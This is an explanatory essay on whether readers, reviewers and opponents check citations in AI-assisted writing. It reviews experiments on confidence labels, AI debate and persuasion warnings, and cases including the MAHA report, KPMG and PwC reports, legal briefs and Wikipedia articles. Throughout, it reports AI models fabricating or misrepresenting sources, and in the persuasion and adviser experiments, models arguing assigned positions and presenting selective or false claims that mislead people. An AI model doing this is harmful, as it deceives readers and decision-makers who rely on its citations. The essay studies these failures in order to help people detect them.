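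People say they check more when the stakes are higher. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% gave an important or high-stakes subject as a reason for double-checking. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they would never trust ChatGPT on "important and complex questions", especially in areas they knew nothing about. None of the studies of clicking and hovering compared high-stakes with low-stakes questions, so it isn't clear how far people do what they say.

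The argument works less well for advocacy. A resident who reads the Harbour Street brief has little personal reason to spend twenty minutes on the traders' survey, since one person's opinion will hardly affect what the council does. But if every resident reasons this way, the council may spend public money based on a claim nobody has checked.

Not checking a citation is also different from trusting a claim more because it has one. Trusting an unchecked citation makes sense if writers expect somebody to check, because that gives them a reason to be careful. But a writer can have a model add twenty citations to a draft with almost no effort, and may publish it without opening any of them. Readers who don't want to check could reasonably treat a claim in such a draft as if it had no citation, but the experiments suggest that most don't.

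### Do labels help?

Developers could instead put a signal beside the answer to show people when to be careful. Warren and colleagues tested several such signals in an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about snake plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong physics answer multiplied two numbers instead of dividing them, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

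Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a label or speech bubble giving the chatbot's confidence as high or low, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, or source icons with cautious or confident wording. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

People barely noticed the errors: they rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. No two types of signal differed significantly in how accurate people thought the answer was.

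The level of confidence shown mattered slightly more than the design of the signal. Among people who saw a statement of confidence, answers marked as high confidence received an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those marked as low confidence received 3.62. The difference between correct and incorrect answers was almost exactly the same (3.77 against 3.62). The researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was correct, so a label could push people toward the wrong judgment as easily as the right one. The labels changed how much people doubted the answers but didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

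A label that tracked the model's real error rate might do better, but this experiment couldn't show that. It also couldn't show whether sources help people who use them, because participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the source icons.

People also rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, whether the answers were right or wrong. The higher stakes seem to have made people more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their opinions changed sharply only after the researchers revealed which answers were right. Among people who had seen a statement of confidence, trust fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by about half a point if it was right. After that, the type of signal no longer affected trust.

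Opening the sources seems to help. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI's answer, although they still sometimes relied on it too much. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the relevant extract beside the claim. One said they would click on a source but might not bother if rushed, because of the extra work.

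### Hearing the other side

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave people the opposing case as well. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. Each judge read a claim, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, and decided whether it was true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources the researchers had supplied, and the judge could question either copy. In the others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer, which was wrong about half the time. The judge then decided again.

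The single adviser is the closest match in these experiments to AI-written advocacy, because it defends an assigned position and cites sources for it. Its effect looks small over all the sessions, but the paper also breaks down the results by whether the adviser was right and whether the judge initially agreed with it. The two middle rows of this table come from combining those groups.

| What the judge heard | Correct before | Correct after |
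|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |
| One adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges tended to follow the single adviser whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer. When it argued for the wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. The citations may have contributed to this, but the experiment had no version without them.

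The debates made people more accurate, and not just by making everyone doubtful. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. The debates also made people's confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, which measures the squared gap between confidence and the truth (lower is better), was 0.231, compared with 0.335 for the single adviser. Someone who always answered "50% sure" would score 0.25, so even after a debate people's confidence was only slightly more informative than that.

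Debate had a clear advantage over a single adviser only for judges with mainstream beliefs. Sceptical judges ended up right 69.0% of the time after a debate and 64.3% after hearing one adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. The 896 sessions came from 68 people who each judged many claims, so the results are less certain than if each session had involved a different person.

A debate has one large advantage over checking citations because the opposing debater can bring up evidence that the first one left out, such as the repaving of Harbour Street or a study that found no effect on shops. But each session took about 11 minutes, and every claim had a known answer that one debater always defended. Many disputes in advocacy are about what to do, and a debate about those may leave readers better informed without making either answer "correct".

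### Warning people in advance

Warning readers takes much less effort. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who each discussed a political issue with a model instructed to change their mind. One experiment used GPT-4.1 and housing policy, and the other used Grok 4.5 and fifteen political questions. Before the conversation, some people read a short notice saying that language models can be told to persuade and "may present information in a biased or selective way". Orchinik and Rand estimate that, across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48.1%.

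"About half" is probably less precise than it sounds. Without a warning, attitudes moved an average of 8.4 points toward the model's side on a 100-point scale. When the researchers combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the movement by only 2.1 points. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so dividing one by the other isn't quite valid, but they suggest the size of the benefit depends on how the results are combined. In the second experiment, telling people which side the model would argue for worked no better than the general notice.

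The warnings made people harder to persuade, but Orchinik and Rand did not measure whether they also made people more accurate. Most of the issues have reasonable arguments on both sides, so there was often no correct answer. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly, which suggests that people mostly doubted the specific conversation. Some of that doubt is deserved, since models tend to make more false claims when pushed to be persuasive. But a reader who trusts every sentence less also trusts the accurate ones less, and the warnings don't help readers tell which sentences are accurate.

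The same warning would also be hard to give to readers of an op-ed. A chatbot company can put a notice above a conversation, but an advocate who hasn't disclosed the use of AI won't add one to an article. Readers already know that an op-ed is trying to persuade them, so a reminder might have less effect.

### When the readers are experts

Academic peer reviewers should be better placed than most people to catch a misrepresented source, because they know the field and have agreed to scrutinize the paper. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers, 30 of whom answered as reviewers. Of these, 76.7% said they do not thoroughly check references, and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a paper they reviewed. With so few reviewers, the share who don't check thoroughly could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, even if the sample were random. It could well be higher than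 the reported 76.7%, because people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys.

Many authors don't check their citations either. In the same survey, 41.5% said they copy reference details without checking them, and 17.3% of those who use AI tools said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them. When asked who is mainly responsible for accurate citations, 91.5% named the authors and 3.2% named the reviewers.

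Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, asked reviewers how they decide what to check, interviewing 12 and surveying another 203 from two large computing conferences. The interviewees checked selectively and gave citations a lower priority than questions such as whether the research was new. They looked hardest at sources central to a paper's argument, such as a rival method, and tended to skip background citations if the surrounding text sounded reasonable. One said the main reason to open a reference was to learn something, not to check the citation.

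In the survey, 87.7% named lack of time as an obstacle, 63.1% had trouble finding the exact passage in the source, 43.3% mentioned unfamiliar fields, and 40.4% couldn't always get access to the cited paper. One interviewee said that without good knowledge of the field, "90% of the citations can't be verified". Fang and colleagues also read the reviewer guidelines of six major conferences, and none explained how to judge whether a particular citation supports its claim. Only about 3% of the authors they emailed for the survey gave usable answers, and researchers who respond to a survey about checking citations probably care about it more than most.

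Readers with these habits would rarely check a policy brief's weakest citations. A statistic in the opening paragraph looks like background, but it may be what persuades the reader. Overstatements also tend to sound reasonable in context. Reviewers who can't find the supporting passage can't tell whether it is missing or they overlooked it. When Fang and colleagues asked what tools would help, the most common request, from 35.5% of respondents, was for one that finds the exact supporting passage.

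### A hundred readers

Even if each reader is careless, a widely read text might seem safe because somebody will notice. Suppose the campaign posts its cycle-lane brief online, and each reader has a 5% chance of noticing that the traders' survey doesn't support "Protected cycle lanes increase shop takings". If *p* is the chance for one reader and *n* is the number of readers, then

chance that someone notices = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

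If each reader independently has a 5% chance of noticing a misrepresented source, the chance that at least one of 100 readers notices it is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

Five percent is probably too high for the general public, since people seldom click on sources. The bigger problem is that the formula assumes one reader's failure to notice an error doesn't make the next reader's more likely, which is false when readers miss it for the same reason. The formula doesn't require readers to be equally careful. If five of the hundred always noticed the error and the other 95 never did, someone would be certain to catch it.

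Readers may leave a citation unchecked for many reasons. The survey may be behind a paywall, or the sentence about the repaving may be on page 40. The brief's readers may be mostly the campaign's supporters, who have little wish to doubt it. Readers may also assume that someone else has already checked a citation that has appeared many times. Xu and colleagues found one machine-learning paper cited under the same wrong title in 16 papers at three leading conferences. They suspect that the error came from a website's "cite" button, and each author who copied it missed a chance to notice it.

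Suppose that nine in ten distortions are impossible for ordinary readers to detect, for example because the source is behind a paywall, and that each reader has a 50% chance of noticing any one of the rest. The average chance per reader is still 5%. But with 100 readers, the chance that anyone notices a distortion picked at random is now only about 10%, because none of them can detect the other 90%.

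Readers who notice a suspicious citation may not report it. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 44.4% of respondents said they would either ignore a suspicious reference or look into it privately. One reviewer interviewed by Fang and colleagues avoided strong criticism in unfamiliar fields. A casual reader of a campaign's website has even less reason to speak up, and may not know whom to tell. If each reader has a 5% chance of noticing, and only one in ten of those who notice says so publicly, each reader's chance of doing both is 0.5%.

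| Readers | Someone notices (independent readers) | Someone notices and reports (independent readers) | Someone notices (nine in ten undetectable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 10% |

A larger audience makes up for readers who keep quiet, but not for an obstacle that all readers share. If the traders' survey is behind a paywall, one person with a copy and an hour to read it is more likely to catch the error than another thousand people without a copy.

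## How misrepresented sources in published documents were found

Most readers don't check citations, and most of the known cases began with one person who had a particular reason to check. These cases involve a government health report, consulting firms' marketing, newsletter posts and court briefs, which are much closer to advocacy than the texts in most experiments. They aren't a random sample, so they show how people find bad citations but not how common they are.

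### Reporters who wrote to the researchers

In May 2025 the Trump administration published its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic illness in children. It listed possible causes such as pesticides, food colouring and overprescribed medicine. The administration presented it as a foundation for new policy, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said it drew on "gold-standard" science and cited more than 500 sources.

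NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reports that seven of the MAHA report's sources did not seem to exist. Two reporters tried the links, looked through the journals' tables of contents, searched Google for exact titles and wrote to the researchers named. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes learned from NOTUS that the report named her as first author of a paper she had not written. A search for the title of a supposed study on asthma drugs returned only the MAHA report.

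The reporters also learned of errors that a title search would not have revealed. The report cited a review as showing that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's statisticians, told them that it had not covered therapy and had only compared newer antidepressants with each other and with a placebo. The report cited Mariana Figueiro's study in a passage on screens and children's sleep, but her subjects were college students. Harold Farber, the supposed first author of the asthma paper, had done similar research, but he said the report's conclusions would be "clearly an overgeneralization" of that work. His data came from one public insurance programme in Texas between 2011 and 2015, while the report made a claim about the whole country in 2025.

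The White House blamed "formatting issues", but these do not explain why the report cited studies of the wrong people or the wrong treatment. The administration removed the seven missing references, and a health department spokesperson said "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same".

Nobody admitted using AI. PolitiFact calls it the "likely culprit" and reports that the White House press secretary referred a question about AI to the health department, which did not reply to PolitiFact. PolitiFact also slightly misreports what NOTUS found. It credits NOTUS with finding seven problematic citations, four to papers that don't exist and three that mischaracterized real ones. NOTUS had reported seven nonexistent papers, in addition to the mischaracterized ones. It described four nonexistent papers and three mischaracterized ones in detail, which may explain the mistake.

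### Consulting reports on AI

KPMG, one of the "big four" accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience* in October 2025. The report promoted agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with short case studies of companies said to be using it. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reported that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 loosely matched a real source but had a paraphrased title or other invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

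An automated search flagged the KPMG report. GPTZero's staff then looked for the source that each citation most likely referred to and compared it with the claim. GPTZero gains from finding errors because it sells AI-detection software and a citation checker, Hallucination Check, which its article recommends at the end. However, it published its verdict on every citation, so anyone can repeat the work. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the Financial Times verified the errors, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them.

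GPTZero rated the references in one table and how well they supported KPMG's claims in another. The counts below combine the two tables for the 33 sources that GPTZero could identify.

| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, while six of the 16 "hallucinated" ones led to a page that did. The sample is small, but it suggests that checking whether a reference is correct reveals little about whether the source supports the claim. Some of the ratings are also debatable. For example, GPTZero lowered one source to "partial support" because it came from a low-quality website, and failed another because its footnote seemed to come two paragraphs after the claim.

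In most of the failures, the source was about the right company but did not mention AI agents. KPMG described the Austrian electricity firm Verbund as using agents to analyse data in real time. The likely source, a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, doesn't mention AI agents. KPMG cited a 2019 press release for a claim about agents on a Japanese railway, but the release doesn't mention AI at all. The source for a claim about the Dutch telecoms company KPN uses the word "agents" to mean human staff.

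GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. This explanation fits the evidence that models search for what a request assumes, but it is an inference. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

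City AM also wrote that KPMG "contradicts its own data", because the report put the share of chief executives who rank AI as their top investment priority at 55%, while another KPMG publication put it at 71%. GPTZero had listed this among discrepancies that "may have a plausible explanation". City AM left out that caution, which made its claim stronger than GPTZero's.

By August 2026 GPTZero had published another investigation under the same title, about four reports from PwC Middle East. One of them, *Transforming Governance*, promoted Citizen Pulse, a system for collecting the public's views, and said that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia used it. GPTZero opened the cited pages and found that none mentioned Citizen Pulse, so the citations didn't support the claim. Two of the pages were the home pages of government services. GPTZero also suggested that PwC had invented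 the product. Whether that is right depends on what the report meant by "Citizen Pulse", because PwC did run surveys under that name in Australia between 2018 and 2023.

Only four citations across the four reports met GPTZero's definition of a fake. In most of its examples, the source is real but doesn't contain the cited fact. One PwC report put the number of public charging points in China at 13 million and cited the International Energy Agency, whose figure was 3.58 million. GPTZero picked out three claims from each of the other reports, so these examples can't be used to calculate an error rate.

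One link in the PwC reports still contained a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses. The tag is good evidence that somebody got the link from ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the sentence citing it. PwC did not explain the errors. It told the Financial Times that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*. New citations would help only if the claims are true and sources exist to support them.

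City AM reports that the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government in October 2025 for a report that contained several errors caused by AI. A paying client can ask for a refund, a remedy the public did not have with the free MAHA report.

### Quotations that nobody could find

Early in 2026, Peter Vandermeersch, a fellow in "journalism and society" at the publisher Mediahuis, wrote about a project on the future of journalism by Columbia University's Tow Center and the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). He had previously edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run Mediahuis's Irish division. His article quoted eight commentators. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, suspected that AI had been used and searched for the quotations, but could not find them in the project or anywhere else.

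One of the eight tells the story in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). After van den Bos contacted her, she spent some time looking for an occasion when she might have said the words. Google's AI summary led her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on another subject. Van den Bos then checked Vandermeersch's newsletter and found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts.

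Vandermeersch admitted using AI, and Mediahuis suspended him. He said he had summarized reports with AI tools and trusted the summaries as he wrote from them, and that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. The CJR writer objects that there was nothing to paraphrase because she had never said anything like it. It matters which text a writer checks against, because if Vandermeersch had compared his posts with the AI summaries, he might have found nothing wrong. Research agents that write from one another's notes have the same problem.

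### Briefs with an opponent

Court filings are the best-documented form of advocacy. A brief argues for one side and cites authorities, mostly earlier decisions, in support. It goes to an opponent who wants to defeat it and a judge who has to rule on it. If the judge finds a bad citation, a public decision often records what was wrong and what happened to the lawyer.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe a real decision that a lawyer misrepresented. In May 2025 the defence in *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a federal case in Pennsylvania, asked the court to dismiss a defamation claim. The defence wrote in its brief that a Pennsylvania appeals court had "emphasized" in *Blackwell v. Eskin* that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell v. Eskin* would appear in a search of any legal database, but the decision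 contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint. The plaintiff responded three weeks later, and Liu and colleagues cite that response as an example of how the other side has to check citations when a lawyer doesn't.

Opposing lawyers do not always point out false citations. A California appeals court fined a lawyer over invented authorities but awarded the other side nothing because its lawyers had not alerted the court to them, according to a summary in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026). In another case, the judge caught seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. According to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a news agency report, a law clerk had found invented quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The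 judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI tools.

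Part of the decline may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases there in October. The total then grew by 150 in about six weeks, so at least 33 of the new entries must date from before the fourth quarter, and the recent figures may still rise. Better models don't fully explain the decline either. When Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents, the share of citations to nonexistent or misnamed cases was 1.2% for the best release of 2024 but 6.6% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models may have improved.

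*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated errors. It includes warnings as well as penalties, and nobody knows how many faulty filings went unnoticed. Most entries involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

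The entries count separate kinds of error. These three show how much the mix can vary.

| Case | Fabricated | Misquoted | Misrepresented | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | 10 | 1 | 7 | $5,000 fine |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* (2025) | 4 | 2 | 5 | $6,000 in sanctions |
| *Matter of Matos* (2025) | 0 | 0 | 3 | Public censure |

*Mata v. Avianca* became famous for cases that ChatGPT made up, but the database also lists seven misrepresented authorities in it. *Matter of Matos* is less typical because misrepresentation alone led to the penalty. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* reports that 91% of the database's 342 US cases up to October 2025 involved invented cases or citations. Social Science Space also ranks fabricated citations first among incidents up to December 2025, with misrepresented precedents and false quotations also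 common.

Some lawyers correct a faulty citation but keep the claim it was meant to support. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, decided in November 2026, in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left in the false statements of law. According to Vaquill, an Oregon court had already called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the points those cases were supposed to prove.

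Even in court, people usually infer the use of AI. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in the database, of which only 117 name a tool. Most of the rest list it as "implied" or "unidentified". In December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer denied using AI to write that part, and the court did not decide where the cases had come from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a commercial tracker of AI failures still listed the case, with generative AI as the system involved. The entry reported her denial accurately, but the court's decision doesn't support that classification.

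The exact request to the AI rarely becomes public, but it did in an English assault case. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked it for a victim statement. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) quotes the prompt, which asked for the "most tear-jerking" statement possible and one that would "achieve the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal upheld the four-year sentence, but the judges said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The police took the officer off frontline duty. It is not clear whether the statement distorted what the mother had said, but the officer had asked for a statement that would sway the judge rather than an accurate account.

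### When someone checks every article

Unlike anyone in the other cases, Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new Wikipedia editors, checked a whole group of texts without waiting for a suspicious citation. It used the detector Pangram to scan all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022, and Pangram flagged 178 as AI-written. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources (Wiki Education, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*).

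The staff expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles. In more than two thirds of the articles, plausible sentences cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Most of the edits that the organization later reversed had looked acceptable at first.

Wikipedia articles are supposed to be neutral, so a request to persuade can't explain these failures. The contributors were also beginners, and the organization doesn't report the same check on articles that Pangram hadn't flagged. Without that comparison, the share of failures caused by AI is unknown.

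Wiki Education has since built its process around checking claims against their sources. According to its follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff use a flag from Pangram only to decide which text to examine. The contributor then has to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarizes, and can keep the text if they succeed. This returns most of the work to the person who added the citation.

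### Why the known cases are mostly fabrications

| Document | Who noticed | First sign of trouble | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | Two reporters | Papers missing from the journals | Inferred |
| KPMG report | GPTZero | Titles that matched no source | Inferred |
| PwC reports | GPTZero | References that its tool flagged | Inferred, apart from one ChatGPT link |
| Vandermeersch's posts | A freelance journalist | Quotations that no search could find | Admitted |
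| Court filings | Opponents and judges | Often a case that doesn't exist | Usually inferred |
| Wikipedia articles | Wiki Education's staff | A detector's flag | Inferred |

In the first four cases, the investigation started with something a search could not find. The people misquoted helped prove the errors but did not discover them, and Keyes, McKenzie and the CJR writer all heard about the citations from journalists. Researchers seldom read every document that cites them.

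McKenzie's paper was real, and the reporters might never have written to her if seven other papers had not been missing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, too, the court examined the brief closely because it contained cases that nobody could find. Readers don't have this reason to look further when every source in a document is real.

Fabrication is also easier to prove than misrepresentation, because it takes only a lookup and not what Hicks calls "a careful read of the cited case". It is harder to dispute, too, because an author can't defend citing a paper that doesn't exist. An author accused of misrepresentation can argue at length about whether a study of college students applies to children.

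This can strongly distort the list of known cases. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 policy briefs contain a fabricated source and another 300 contain only misrepresented ones. If people catch 40% of the first group and 2% of the second, the public learns about 20 briefs with fabrications and 6 with only misrepresented sources. Fabrication then appears in 77% of the known cases but only 14% of all faulty briefs.

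The real figures are consistent with this. Fabrication appears in 91% of the US court cases that Burton counted, but in 7% of the Wikipedia articles that staff checked in full. This gap is what one would expect if misrepresented sources mostly escape notice, but it can't measure the distortion, because legal briefs and encyclopedia articles are different kinds of text and courts may write about only the worst errors. Zhao and colleagues found that many fabricated sources also escape notice, even in peer review.

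### An order for checking a citation

Few readers can spend a month on 178 articles. The cases suggest an order that puts the limited time where it is most useful.

1. **Choose the claims that the argument depends on.** In the PwC report, this is the claim that four governments already use Citizen Pulse, and in the cycle-lane brief it is "Protected cycle lanes increase shop takings." A useful test is whether the recommendation would survive without the claim. Background facts can wait, even if their citations look sloppy.

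2. **Open the source.** If the link is dead or missing, search for the exact title in quotation marks and then look in the issue of the journal where it should be. NOTUS found its missing papers this way. A failed search is not proof by itself, since many of KPMG's wrong titles led to real pages under other names. If the citation is to a home page, as with PwC's, ask which page the writer meant.

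3. **Search it for the number, name or quotation.** A search for "Citizen Pulse" takes a few seconds. Use a short, distinctive phrase, because a longer one may fail over a single changed word. A missing number may be the result of a calculation or sit in an image, so look at the tables before deciding that it isn't there. A match doesn't settle the matter either. A reader who searched the KPN page for "agents" and stopped at the first result would have accepted the claim.

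4. **Read the surrounding paragraph and the stated limits.** Look for who took part, where and when, and what the researchers compared with what. In a scientific paper, most of this is in the abstract and the methods section. That would have been enough to catch the college students in Figueiro's study and the missing therapy in McKenzie's. In the Harbour Street survey, the next sentence mentions the repaving.

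5. **Compare strength and scope.** Write down the strongest sentence that the source would justify and put it next to the claim. For Farber's research, that sentence would be about one insurance programme in Texas before 2016, and the MAHA report's claim was about American children in 2025. Check the verb as well, because "rose after" is weaker than "increased".

If a source is behind a paywall or too technical to judge, a reader can ask the writer or the researcher. The writer should be able to quote the paragraph that supports the claim, as Wiki Education requires of its contributors. The researcher may reply to an email. McKenzie needed only two sentences to explain what her review had compared.
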